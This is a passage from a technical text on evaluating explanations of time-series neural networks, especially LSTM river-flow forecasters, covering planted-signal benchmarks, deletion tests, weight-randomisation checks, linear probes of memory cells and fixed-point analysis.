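We can check an attribution for the three-day rain network by hand, because we know that its forecast is $0.64\,x_1 + 0.8\,x_2 + x_3$. A trained LSTM has no such short formula. We can compare its forecast with the river's measured flow a few days later, but we have no measurement of how much last Tuesday's rain contributed to that forecast.

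This matters more because attribution methods can give different results on the same task, as Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*. *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (Šimić, Veas and Sabol, 2025) shows several methods marking different parts of one series as important for the same prediction. According to Ismail, practitioners have no clear way to tell which method is more reliable.

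Researchers test explanations in two main ways when they have no correct answer to check them against. They build artificial data with a signal in a known place, or they replace the inputs that a method ranked highest and measure how much the model's output changes.

### Planting a signal

Ismail and colleagues did both in their 2020 benchmark. They generated 70 artificial datasets by combining ten arrangements of the signal with seven kinds of background series. Each series had 50 variables and 50 time steps. The signal was usually a block of values raised or lowered by 1, as in their earlier test. The largest blocks covered more than 35 per cent of the values and the smallest less than 5 per cent.

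They trained four kinds of network: an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a transformer and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides filters along the series. They then applied ten attribution methods, including saliency, integrated gradients and sampled Shapley values, and used randomly shuffled scores as a control. They reported results only for networks with an accuracy above 95 per cent, so these networks must have found the signal.

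Precision measures how much of the highlighted score falls on the signal, and recall measures how much of the signal's score the highlighting captures:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{R_{\mathrm{hit}}}{R_{\mathrm{hit}} + R_{\mathrm{false}}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{R_{\mathrm{hit}}}{R_{\mathrm{hit}} + R_{\mathrm{missed}}}$$

Here $R_{\mathrm{hit}}$ is the total score of the highlighted signal inputs, $R_{\mathrm{false}}$ is the total score of the highlighted noise inputs, and $R_{\mathrm{missed}}$ is the total score of the signal inputs that were not highlighted. Suppose two signal inputs have scores of 5 and 1, two noise inputs have scores of 3 and 1, and we highlight the two inputs with the highest scores. Precision is 5/8, or 0.63, and recall is 5/6, or 0.83. Recall is high even though we missed one of the two signal inputs, because the missed input has a low score. The measure therefore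 gives only a small penalty for vanishing saliency.

Ismail and colleagues also computed both measures for time steps and variables separately. The methods identified the right time steps more often than the right variables, and the choice of network affected the results more than the choice of method. Results were poor for the LSTM, whose accuracy fell in much the same way whether the researchers replaced the inputs that a method had ranked highest or randomly chosen ones. They concluded that an LSTM is very hard to interpret with any of these methods. Ismail's thesis attributes this to vanishing saliency.

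Šimić and colleagues object to using precision and recall in this way because a network may need only a fraction of the planted signal. A rough calculation supports them. If the background is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average of 25 signal values has a standard deviation of only 0.2, so the two classes, at 1 and −1, are easy to tell apart. A large block has at least 875 values, so a network could ignore 97 per cent of it and still be almost perfectly accurate. A faithful map would then leave most of the block blank. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not need every informative input, which is one reason they also tested the effect of replacing inputs.

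The objection applies less to precision, since a network gains nothing by relying on noise. It also does not explain why the LSTM's highest-ranked inputs mattered little more than random ones. Developers can now run similar tests with *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for synthetic data with known signals.

Ismail and colleagues consider unfaithful explanations seriously harmful and argue that, in many situations, having no interpretation is better than trusting a wrong one. For example, a duty officer without an explanation may check the rain gauges before issuing a warning, but may see no need to check them if a map wrongly attributes the forecast to heavy rain upstream.

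### Rescaling in two steps

Since the methods found time steps more reliably than variables, Ismail and colleagues propose scoring the two separately. Their temporal saliency rescaling works on top of any attribution method:

1. Compute the usual map of scores, $R(X)$.
2. Set every variable at one time step to zero, compute the map again, and add up the absolute changes across the whole map. The sum is that step's time score. Repeat for every step.
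3. At each step whose time score exceeds a threshold, do the same for one variable at a time to obtain variable scores.
4. Multiply the time score by the variable score.

For a TCN, rescaling raised the area under the precision–recall curve for plain saliency from 0.225 to 0.335 with a block that moved from one series to the next, and from 0.331 to 0.399 with a fixed block. Ismail and colleagues show clearer maps for the other networks too, but these figures are for the TCN alone. Rescaling is slow. For a river model with 365 days and five variables, it takes 365 extra maps for the time scores and up to 1,825 more for the variables. A faster version, which scores each variable once for the whole year, takes 370 extra maps in total.

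The method measures changes in the map rather than in the forecast, so it can fail if the map is poorly chosen. In the rain network, the gradients are 0.64, 0.8 and 1 however much it rains. Removing a day doesn't change them, so rescaled saliency is zero for every day. If we start from gradient times input instead, the time scores are 3.2, 0 and 1, the same as the contributions.

### Deletion tests for forecasts

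To test explanations of forecasts, Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2021), in *Evaluation of interpretability methods for multivariate time series forecasting*, measure how far the forecast moves. They rank the inputs by their scores and replace the top $k$ with random values of the same variables from the data. The area over the perturbation curve for regression (AOPCR) is the average fall in the forecast as $k$ goes from 1 to $K$:

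$$\mathrm{AOPCR}_\tau = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(F_\tau(X) - \mathbb{E}\big[F_\tau(X_{\setminus 1:k})\big]\Big)$$

$F_\tau$ is the forecast for step $\tau$ of the horizon, $X_{\setminus 1:k}$ is the input after the replacements, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many random draws. Ozyegen and colleagues set $K$ to 10 and average the result over all steps of the horizon.

The ablation percentage threshold (APT) is the smallest share of the inputs that one must replace, in order of rank, to move the forecast by a set proportion, here 10 per cent. With $m$ inputs, it is

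$$\mathrm{APT}_\tau = \min\left\{\frac{k}{m} : F_\tau(X_{\setminus 1:k}) < 0.9\, F_\tau(X)\right\}$$

If the forecast never moves that far, the APT is 100 per cent. A good ranking has a high AOPCR and a low APT. The researchers also run both tests from the other end of the ranking, on the inputs that lower the forecast most.

In the rain network, suppose every replacement value is 2 centimetres. Ranking by contribution puts the first day at the top and the third day next. Replacing the first day lowers the forecast from 4.2 to 2.28, and replacing the third as well raises it to 3.28. With $K = 2$, the AOPCR is (1.92 + 0.92)/2 = 1.42, and the APT is one third. Saliency ranks the third day first and the second day next, and replacing them in that order raises the forecast from 4.2 to 5.2 and then to 6.8. Its AOPCR is −1.8 and its APT is 100 per cent. The gradients give exactly how much one more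 centimetre of rain would add to the forecast, but saliency fails the test because the test measures contributions.

Ozyegen and colleagues tested an LSTM, a feed-forward network and gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. The models forecast household electricity use, sales at Rossmann drug stores, sales at Walmart stores, and the blood glucose of six people with diabetes (the Ohio data). The researchers compared SHAP with omission, a simpler method that replaces one input at a time with a mean and records how the forecast changes. Global omission uses the mean of the whole series, and local omission uses the mean of the input window. The table shows the LSTM's results for inputs that raise the forecast, with the AOPCR first and the APT second.

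| Ranking | Electricity | Rossmann | Walmart | Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.078; 0.8% | 0.031; 18.4% | 0.235; 1.0% | 0.079; 32.1% |
| Global omission | 0.064; 1.3% | 0.050; 10.3% | 0.235; 1.5% | 0.079; 31.1% |
| Local omission | 0.055; 5.0% | 0.032; 21.9% | 0.132; 0.5% | 0.021; 64.0% |
| Random | 0.000; 60.4% | 0.000; 54.7% | 0.003; 2.5% | 0.000; 71.6% |

Across all models, Ozyegen and colleagues rank SHAP first, then global omission, then local omission. SHAP clearly led for the tree models. For the LSTM, it did best on the electricity data, did worse than global omission on the Rossmann data and roughly tied elsewhere. All the methods beat random ranking by a wide margin on at least three datasets, which is more encouraging than the 2020 benchmark. On the Walmart data, however, replacing 2.5 per cent of the inputs at random was enough to move the forecast by 10 per cent, so the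 APT hardly separates good rankings from bad ones there.

The ranking of the methods can also change with the network. In the group's earlier paper, *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2020), SHAP had a higher AOPCR than global omission for an LSTM on the Rossmann data (0.095 against 0.085). The 2021 study used an LSTM with different settings, and the ranking reversed. To find out which method suits its own LSTM, an agency would have to run the test on that LSTM, preferably for each day of the horizon separately, because the average could hide a poor explanation of day three.

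### Series the model has never seen

The main objection to deletion tests is that replacement values, like the baselines of attribution methods, can create series unlike any in the training data. The forecast may then change because the series is unusual, even if the replaced values were unimportant. Šimić and colleagues saw a classifier's probability drop from 1 to 0 after minimal changes, whether or not the changed values were relevant.

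The choice of replacement can reverse the ranking of methods. *xECGArch* reports tests on networks that analyse electrocardiograms. For one network, when the researchers filled the gaps by interpolation, a version of relevance propagation scored 0.852 and gradient times input scored 0.240. When they filled the gaps with zeros, the scores were 0.350 and 0.712. In the rain network, replacing values with 0 instead of 2 would raise saliency's AOPCR from −1.8 to 1.

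One reply is to use realistic replacements. Ismail and colleagues drew theirs from the process that generated the data, which is possible only with artificial series. Ozyegen and colleagues drew from each variable's real values, so each value is plausible but the combination may not be. Another reply is to measure how unusual the altered series are. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) estimates how densely the real data fill the region around an altered series and computes two measures of the distance between the real and altered data.

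Šimić and colleagues recommend a second run that replaces the least relevant inputs first. If the output changes as fast as it did when the most relevant went first, the cause may be that the altered series is strange. They also tried 23 kinds of replacement and found none that suited every network and dataset, so they advise using several. *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* uses four kinds and measures the effect on a panel of independent classifiers. This shows whether the values marked by the explanation are informative in general, but the model being explained may have used others.

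To avoid the strange inputs, Hooker and colleagues proposed also removing the top-ranked inputs from the training data and then training a new model. But the new model can learn to use substitutes, such as today's temperature for yesterday's, so its accuracy may hardly fall even if the old model relied heavily on the removed inputs.

Ozyegen and colleagues did the reverse and retrained their trees on only the ten inputs that SHAP ranked highest. On the electricity dataset, the error rose from 0.0426 to 0.0449, a smaller increase than with ten inputs chosen by any of three other methods. On each of the other datasets, at least one of those methods did better than SHAP. The results show that SHAP found useful inputs, but not that the original trees had used them.

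Turbé and colleagues instead trained their networks on data that already contained the kind of noise later used as a replacement, so the noise was not new to the networks. Šimić and colleagues object that this doesn't help someone who has to choose an explanation method for a model that is already trained.

### Randomising the weights

A simpler sanity check needs no replacement values. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues randomised a model's weights and measured how much the attributions changed. If the attributions look the same for a trained network and a random one, they cannot depend much on what the network learned. *TimeREISE* lists passing a sanity check among the requirements for time-series explanations.

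Suppose someone scores each day in the rain network by the amount of rain that fell, which gives 5, 0 and 1. These scores look plausible and resemble the true contributions of 3.2, 0 and 1. If the network kept 0.2 of its memory each day instead of 0.8, the contributions would become 0.2, 0 and 1, and the third day would matter most. The rainfall scores would still be 5, 0 and 1, which shows that they don't reflect how the network works.

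Passing this check proves little. An explanation that reversed the order of the true contributions would be wrong, but its scores would still change with the weights. The check could also wrongly fail a sound method on an LSTM. With small random weights, the forget gates are near 0.5, and the gradient shrinks to about a thousandth over ten steps, so the random network's saliency falls almost entirely on the last few days. A trained network that relies on the last few days would have a similar saliency map.

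### When the tests disagree

If a map marks the planted signal, replacing the marked values should strongly affect the output. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* They hid a pattern, such as a pulse or a wave, in series of 150 noisy values, and made it twice as strong or twice as long in one class as in the other. They trained two convolutional classifiers and explained them with saliency, integrated gradients and occlusion, which replaces parts of the input in turn.

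In seven of eight datasets, the explanations matched the planted pattern better for the class with the stronger or longer pattern. In six of the eight, the other class scored better on the deletion test. For individual series, the correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class. The 2020 benchmark had a similar conflict, because in most cases the methods whose top-ranked inputs lowered accuracy fastest had the lowest precision and recall.

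The planted pattern may be part of the problem. Baer and colleagues note that when a series shifts to a new level, a network may need only the moment of the jump. A map that marks just the jump would then be faithful but would cover little of the pattern. Their classifiers were not recurrent, so the size of the disagreement may differ for an LSTM forecaster. Still, the different results for the two classes suggest that explanations of river forecasts should be scored separately for flood days. Most days in a river record have ordinary flow, so a method could score well on average while explaining floods badly.

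Recent forecasting results do not show that one method is best either. In preliminary tests reported in *NVExplain*, one version of the paper's method had the best or joint best pass rate on three datasets, while integrated gradients led on a fourth, with 76.1 per cent against 67.1 per cent.

Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, as the gradients and contributions in the rain network show. Agreement doesn't prove that they are right either, because several gradient-based methods could all miss the same early storm when the gradient vanishes.

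### What a score can establish

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, ran one of the most careful deletion tests on forecasts so far. They measured how far the forecast moved when they removed the top-ranked inputs (comprehensiveness) and when they kept only those inputs (sufficiency). They divided each measure by how far the forecast moved when they removed all inputs, then subtracted sufficiency from comprehensiveness. A perfect selection scores about 1. They replaced removed values with typical ones for the time of day or with the window's mean, and had every method select the same share of inputs, between 14 and 20 per cent.

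Some of the explanations in the table come from Zheng and colleagues' own model, IB-Forecast, which selects a few inputs and forecasts from them. DLinear is a linear model, and the Temporal Fusion Transformer is partly recurrent.

| Explanation | Model explained | Electrical transformer, hourly | Electrical transformer, 15 minutes | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own selection | IB-Forecast | 0.950 | 0.923 | 0.848 |
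| Occlusion | IB-Forecast | 0.820 | 0.637 | 0.703 |
| Integrated gradients | IB-Forecast | 0.567 | 0.547 | 0.768 |
| Dynamask | IB-Forecast | 0.310 | 0.216 | 0.389 |
| Random | IB-Forecast | −0.682 | −0.547 | −0.591 |
| The model's exact weights | DLinear | 0.387 | 0.521 | 0.838 |
| Attention and variable weights | Temporal Fusion Transformer | −1.478 | −0.347 | 0.420 |

DLinear's attribution is mathematically exact because each forecast is a weighted sum of past values and the weights are known, yet it scored only 0.387 on the hourly data. Zheng and colleagues explain that DLinear spreads influence over the whole window, so no small set of inputs can reproduce the forecast. The score therefore measures both whether the explanation is right and whether the model relies on few inputs. A river model that adds up a whole winter's snow could get a low score even with a perfect explanation.

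A correct explanation can score below zero. In the rain network, if we remove days by replacing their values with 2 centimetres, removing every day moves the forecast from 4.2 to 4.88, a change of 0.68. Removing only the first day, which contributed most, moves it by 1.92, but keeping only the first day moves it by 2.6. The score is (1.92 − 2.6)/0.68 = −1. The Temporal Fusion Transformer's score of −1.478 is therefore a reason for suspicion, but does not by itself prove that the attention weights are unfaithful.

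High scores need the same care. When Zheng and colleagues trained a version of their model without a limit on the number of inputs, it selected all of them and scored a perfect 1, which does not show which inputs mattered. IB-Forecast also has an advantage in this comparison because the test replaces removed values in the same way as the model treats unselected inputs. The gradient methods had to be applied to a smoothed copy of the model because the original's on–off selection has no useful gradient.

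*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives another example of a test that is easy to pass. Some evaluations test for completeness, which means that the scores add up to the right total. Integrated gradients satisfy this by construction. In the rain network, an explanation that assigned the entire 4.2 to the dry second day would also pass.

A deletion score that is clearly better than random and stable across several kinds of replacement is evidence that the highlighted inputs together strongly affect this model's forecasts. It does not show that the method divides the credit among them correctly. If a network relies on Monday's rain but a method splits the credit between Monday and Tuesday, replacing both days will move the forecast just as far as it would with the correct division. Telling the two divisions apart would require replacing each day separately.

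## What do the memory cells of a trained forecaster represent?

A deletion test can show that a forecast depends on last winter's weather, but not in what form the network stored that information until spring. If one memory cell tracked the amount of snow, a hydrologist could compare its value with the snow on the ground and might notice a fault before it affected the forecast. Researchers have looked for such cells mainly in river models, because hydrologists know roughly which stores of water a catchment must have.

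### How far back the memory reaches

In their 2019 study, Kratzert and colleagues trained a separate ten-cell LSTM for each of two American rivers, with 365 days of weather as input. The Clearwater River drains 3,357 square kilometres, and 56 per cent of its precipitation falls at temperatures below freezing. The Little River drains 105 square kilometres and gets no snow.

The researchers first asked how many past days influenced each forecast. For every day in about 13 years of test data, they computed integrated gradients with average weather as the baseline, then added up the scores of the five weather variables for each past day. Starting from the oldest day, they moved forward until this total changed by more than 0.002 from one day to the next, and counted all days from that point on as influential.

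For the snowy river, the influence reached back less than 10 to 20 days between mid-July and late October. It lengthened through the winter to 140 to 150 days by about 10 April and stayed there until early June, when it dropped sharply as the last snow melted. For the river without snow, the influence reached back 10 to 15 days in summer and peaked at about 120 days in the wet season. A long memory alone therefore doesn't show that a network has learned about snow.

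Kratzert and colleagues conclude that the network uses the whole winter during the melting season, which fits April well but not June. 145 days before 10 April is mid-November, near the start of the snow season, but 145 days before 9 June is mid-January, so by then the network no longer used the early winter.

The seasonal pattern is more convincing than the exact number of days, which depends on a threshold of 0.002 that they chose by hand to filter out noise. The method also detects only abrupt changes. If the daily scores rose by 0.001 a day for fifty days, those days would add about 1.3 to the rescaled forecast without crossing the threshold. The scores also add up to a larger total when the river is far above its usual level, which may explain part of the contrast between spring and summer.

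### A cell that tracks snow

Kratzert and colleagues then compared each cell with three stores of water: snow, upper soil, and groundwater. They had no measurements of these stores, so they used estimates from an established hydrological model, a substitute they call far from optimal. Several cells in each network had an average correlation above 0.5 with at least one store, and in the snowy basin some correlated strongly with snow. The cells matched groundwater better for the river that depends less on it, and the researchers could not explain why.

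A correlation of 0.5 is easy to reach with seasonal data. Two yearly sine waves have a correlation of 0.5 when their peaks are two months apart. A cell that only followed the calendar could therefore be mistaken for one that represents stored snow, even if the cell peaked in February and the snow peaked in April.

The researchers examined the cell with the highest correlation with snow more closely by computing integrated gradients for its value instead of for the forecast. Precipitation raised the value most, and sunlight lowered it, as it would reduce a real snowpack. The inputs mattered only when the temperature was around or below freezing. The cell began to fill in October 1999, when the temperature fell, and emptied as night temperatures rose above 0 °C. This is better evidence than the correlation, because a cell that only followed the calendar would not respond to precipitation in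 this way. However, it comes from a single year-long sample for one cell.

Training on simulated data avoids relying on an uncertain reference. In *Physics Guided Machine Learning Methods for Hydrology*, Khandelwal, Xu and colleagues (2020) simulated 200 years of hydrology and trained an LSTM to predict the simulated flow from the weather. The snow and soil water are known exactly because the simulator computes the flow from them. Some of the LSTM's hidden values resembled each of these stores, but not very closely, and the snow-like value declined much more gradually than the simulated snow. When the researchers added estimates of both stores from two other networks, trained on the simulated stores, the error in one test fell from 0.72 to 0.50, so the plain LSTM had evidently represented the stores incompletely.

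*Decoding LSTM to Reveal Baseflow Contributions in Fractured and Sedimentary Mountain Basins* (2026) reports strong correlations between an LSTM's cells and the groundwater flow that another model calculated for mountain rivers in New Mexico. But the network had 256 cells, so some were likely to match a slow seasonal series anyway. It also received the amount of water in the snow as an input, so it did not have to work out the snowpack from the weather.

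One can plot ten cells and inspect them all, but larger networks need software. Early visual tools such as LSTMVis and RNNVis were made for language and show which words go with a hidden unit. *Visual Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Network on Multi-dimensional Time-series Forecast* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents MultiRNNExplorer, a tool for networks that forecast air pollution in Hong Kong. These networks can have up to 600 input series, from 15 kinds of measurement in 40 areas around each station. The tool compares each hidden unit's values when an input is high with its values when that input is low, then groups units and inputs that behave alike. Shen and colleagues chose this comparison because altering the inputs is slow and unsuitable when they are correlated. However, correlated inputs can also make the comparison misleading. If ozone is high on sunny days, a unit that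 responds only to sunshine will also appear to respond to ozone.

### Reading the whole memory with a probe

An LSTM can also represent snow through a combination of several cells, for instance as the difference between two. Lees, Reece and colleagues therefore examined all the cells together in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks* (2022). They trained one LSTM with 64 cells to predict the flow of 669 British rivers from precipitation, temperature, potential evaporation and 21 fixed features of each catchment. The network never received data on soil moisture or snow depth.

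They then fitted a linear probe to the finished network:

$$\hat{s}_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 c_{1,t} + \beta_2 c_{2,t} + \dots + \beta_{64} c_{64,t}$$

Here $c_{1,t}$ to $c_{64,t}$ are the cell values on day $t$, and $\hat{s}_t$ is the probe's estimate of a quantity such as soil moisture. Fitting the probe sets the weights $\beta$ and leaves the LSTM unchanged. A penalty on large weights pushes the weights of uninformative cells towards zero. Lees and colleagues used the same weights for every catchment, so the probe could succeed only if the network stored soil moisture in much the same way everywhere. The target values came from ERA5-Land, a global reconstruction of past land conditions that combines a physical model with weather data.

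The median correlation between the probe's estimates and the target was 0.85 for the top 7 centimetres of soil, 0.90 and 0.89 for the next two layers, and 0.77 for the deepest, 1 to 2.9 metres down. For snow the median was 0.84, but only 33 catchments had enough snow to be included. When the researchers fitted the snow probe to all 669 catchments, every weight went to zero.

The paper's abstract gives these results as R² above 0.8, where R² is the share of the variation that the probe accounts for. However, the reported figures are correlations, and squaring them gives R² values of 0.72, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.59 for the four soil layers and 0.71 for snow, so only one of the five exceeds 0.8. These are still good results for quantities that the network was never given.

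A probe can succeed for uninteresting reasons, since soil in Britain is wetter in winter almost everywhere. Lees and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they paired the memory for one catchment with the soil moisture of another. In the second, they shifted the data by 180 days. They fitted new probes each time and obtained these correlations:

| Soil layer | Correct pairing | Another catchment | Shifted by 180 days |
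|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Much of the probe's success does not depend on the catchment, because soils across Britain get wet and dry out at similar times. Using the memory for the right catchment raises the correlation by about 0.15. The scores for the correct pairing differ slightly from the main results above.

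The shift in time tests whether the memory stores more than the season. Shifting by half a year inverts a yearly cycle, but a newly fitted probe can recover it by reversing the signs of its weights. If the memory stored only the season, the probe would have scored about as well after the shift as before. Its score in the second layer instead fell from 0.90 to 0.26, which shows that it was detecting the effects of particular wet and dry spells.

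The probe captured changes in soil moisture better than its absolute level. In a catchment with unusually dry soil, the probe's estimates rose and fell at the right times but stayed near the British average. A small neural network used as a probe reduced this error, which suggests that the memory holds the level in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. However, a more flexible probe can also work out the level from loosely related signals, so its success is weaker evidence of how the LSTM stores information.

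The reference data are also uncertain. When the target was soil moisture estimated from satellites, the median correlation was only 0.64. But the median correlation between the satellite estimates and ERA5-Land was only 0.50, so the lower score may be due to errors in the reference data rather than in the network's memory.

A probe that works while a network is receiving observations may stop working once the network forecasts without them. *Learning Land-Surface Hydrology World Model from Satellite Observations* (2026) describes probes fitted to the states of land-surface models that were still receiving observations. For one version, the correlation between the probe's estimates and soil moisture measured at stations was only 0.59 ten days into a forecast, because the state had drifted away from those used to fit the probe. A flood agency that wanted to monitor a recursive forecaster this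 way would have to check the probe at each step of the forecast horizon.

### Information that the forecast may not use

A successful probe shows that the memory contains information about snow, but the forecast may not depend on that information. In a network with two cells, for example, the forecast might be half the value of the second cell. If the first cell tracks snow perfectly, a probe for snow will succeed, even though changing that cell would have no effect on the forecast.

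Lees and colleagues argue that training shaped the states to reduce errors in the predicted flow, so the information in the states must have been useful. This makes it plausible that the network uses that information, but a probe can construct a quantity that the network never computes. If one cell held recent precipitation and another held recent cold, a weighted sum of the two could resemble snow depth. A value that a probe reads easily can also have little effect on the LSTM's output. In the cell worked out by hand earlier, doubling the memory barely changed the hidden state. A probe on the cell state would show twice as much snow, while that day's forecast would hardly change.

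To find out whether the forecast uses the information, one has to change the state, leave the weather inputs as they are, and run the network forward. In the river model, one could double the value of the snow cell on 1 April. If the cell works as a snow store, the predicted flow should rise once the weather turns warm but not during a cold spell, and the extra flow should stop when the added snow has melted. Csordás and colleagues replaced states in this way to locate symbols in the memory of GRUs, but neither Kratzert and colleagues nor Lees and colleagues altered the cells of their river models.

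MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, studied GraphCast, Google DeepMind's global weather forecaster, which is not an LSTM. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a sum of 32 patterns chosen from a set of 4,096. One pattern was active mainly where there was a tropical cyclone. Used as a cyclone detector, it had an F1 score of 0.48 (1 is perfect), while the best single neuron scored 0.01, so looking at neurons one by one would have missed the pattern.

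The pattern might have marked any strongly rotating air, so MacMillan and Ouellette multiplied its strength by a chosen factor and left the rest of the internal activity unchanged. The predicted storms became stronger when the pattern was strengthened and weaker when it was weakened. They also remained physically consistent when the researchers checked the balance of forces. GraphCast's forecasts therefore depend on this pattern. For two other patterns, which followed the extent of sea ice, the researchers acknowledged that they had found only a correlation.

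They also ran the autoencoder on a GraphCast with random weights and again found daily and yearly cycles, since the weather data contain them. Neither control by Lees and colleagues rules out that a probe could similarly succeed by finding patterns that training did not produce. An LSTM with random weights also accumulates recent rainfall inputs for a few days, so a probe might partly recover topsoil moisture from it. The same probe should recover much less about snow that fell months ago.

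Interventions can mislead in the same way as deletion tests. Setting a snow cell to its winter maximum in August puts the network in a state it has never been in, so the resulting forecast may be weak evidence of how the network normally works. Moderate changes at plausible times of year are safer.

### Cells that are meant to hold water

Some networks have cells designed to represent water. Their equations require everything that enters as precipitation to be stored, released to the river or discarded. In *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the cells of two such networks with satellite-based soil moisture and observation-based snow data. One network had to account for all its water, while the other could also add or remove some. The researchers divided a snowy basin in Colorado into a grid and trained both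 networks only on the flow at two river gauges.

The stored water, averaged over the basin, followed soil moisture well over time, with correlations of up to 0.8. In the strict network, the fast store matched the surface soil better and the slow store matched the deeper soil better, as one would hope. The maps of stored water and soil moisture agreed much less. The satellite product placed the wettest soil in the southwest, while the networks stored most of their water along the western ridge and in the southeast. It is unclear which map is wrong, because a physical model produced a pattern closer to the networks', and the satellite data are coarse and less reliable over snow.

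The match with snow was weaker. Both networks have an outlet meant for water that evaporates or otherwise never reaches the river. Flow through this outlet peaked around February, when evaporation is low, and almost stopped in summer, when evaporation is high. The networks were discarding winter precipitation that should have stayed in the basin as snow. When the snow melted, the strict network had too little water and predicted too little flow, especially in June. The other network made up for this by adding water in May and June.

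The length of the input probably contributed. The strict network received only 60 days of weather and started each forecast with empty stores, so for a forecast on 10 June it had no data on snow that fell before 11 April. But the other network received 180 days, and its snow store was no clearer. The two networks still had NSE scores of 0.76 and 0.81 at the basin's outlet. Wang and colleagues advise against interpreting such states as physical quantities without further validation.

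In contrast, González Planet and Juez (2026), in *Interpreting LSTM and MC-LSTM internal states with hydrological physics*, found cells in mass-conserving LSTMs that correlated above 0.5 with snow in all four Pyrenean basins they studied. A correlation just above 0.5 could again come mostly from the seasonal cycle. The cells they matched to evaporation varied by about as much as evaporation did but correlated weakly with it over time.

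Networks can forecast well with different sets of stores. In *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent*, Wang and Gupta (2026) trained small models separately on 513 American catchments. They scored the models with a form of the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which combines the correlation with errors in the mean and the variability. A perfect score is 1. The median score was 0.81 for LSTMs with one cell and about 0.88 for those with two, and adding more cells hardly helped. The best mass-conserving networks and the best LSTMs both reached 0.90.

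Wang and Gupta also compared models built from prescribed hydrological pathways with more freely connected networks made of the same units. The best models of the two kinds had the same number of stores in about 75 per cent of catchments, but the same structure in only 34 per cent. Even a unit that started as a snow store could change its role with further training on river flow. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a cell represents the process it is named after.

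### How the whole state moves

One can also study how the network's whole state changes over time, instead of labelling individual cells. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) treat a trained recurrent network as a dynamical system, in which a rule determines how each state leads to the next. They look for fixed points, which are states that stay the same as long as the input does. Near a fixed point, even a complicated network behaves almost like a linear one, which is much easier to analyse.

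For a network that updates its state by $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, the procedure is as follows:

1. Hold the input at a constant value $x$ and take many starting states from the network's normal operation.
2. Adjust each state $h$ to make the following quantity as small as possible, where $N$ is the number of values in the state:

$$q(h) = \frac{1}{N}\,\lVert h - F(h, x)\rVert^2$$

3. Where $q$ reaches zero, there is a fixed point $h^*$. Where it is small but not zero, the state moves slowly.
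4. At each fixed point, compute the Jacobian $J$, which describes what happens to small disturbances:

$$h_t - h^* \approx J\,(h_{t-1} - h^*)$$

The eigenvalues of $J$ are the factors by which disturbances in particular directions grow or shrink at each step. If all are below 1 in size, the state returns to the fixed point.

For example, the earlier cell with two resting states, $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$, has three fixed points when its input is 0. They are the solutions of $h = \tanh(2h)$, which are 0 and about ±0.96. The Jacobian at these points is the single number $2(1 - h^2)$. At 0 it is 2, so a disturbance of 0.01 grows to about 0.02 and then 0.04. At ±0.96 it is about 0.17, so a disturbance of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.017 in one step. We can therefore tell, without following any input sequence, that the cell is a switch with two stable positions and that 0 is the boundary between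 them.

Eigenvalues also show how long a memory lasts, as the forget gate does for a single cell. If a network that forecasts river flow represents stored snow, it should have at least one direction with an eigenvalue close to 1 in freezing weather, whichever cells it uses.

Sussillo and Barak tried the method on a 1,000-unit network that had to remember the sign of the last pulse on each of three inputs. They found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each possible combination of signs. Most of the others were saddles, which attract the state from almost every direction but repel it along one. When they gradually increased the size of a pulse, the state passed closer and closer to a saddle and then switched to the next memory, which confirmed that the saddle marked the boundary between the two memories.

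Sussillo and Barak's task closest to forecasting was to output the average of the last two pulses. This requires storing two numbers, which the 100-unit network kept as a position on a nearly flat surface of slow points. Disturbances in all other directions died out quickly. To test this account, they replaced the network with linear rules taken from the nearest slow point. The rules had a mean squared error of 0.0067 when reproducing how the network stored a new pulse, and a larger error of 0.074 when reproducing how it moved the previous pulse into the older position.

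The method works on LSTMs too. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) applied it to networks that classify the sentiment of reviews and found approximate fixed points arranged along a line. The method may also help when two training runs produce very different states. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), networks trained on the same task differ widely in their weights but have the same arrangement of fixed points.

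Forecasters also need to track the season, and a network's fixed points can show how it keeps time. *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) studied networks that had to respond to some symbols according to the time of day. Early in training, the state spiralled into a stable fixed point, so the network stopped tracking the time. As training went on, the magnitude of the largest eigenvalue rose above 1 and the state began to circle the point indefinitely, which gave the network a clock. A river model might develop a similar yearly clock or simply infer the season from temperature and sunlight. An unusually warm winter would be more likely to make the second kind of model infer the wrong season.

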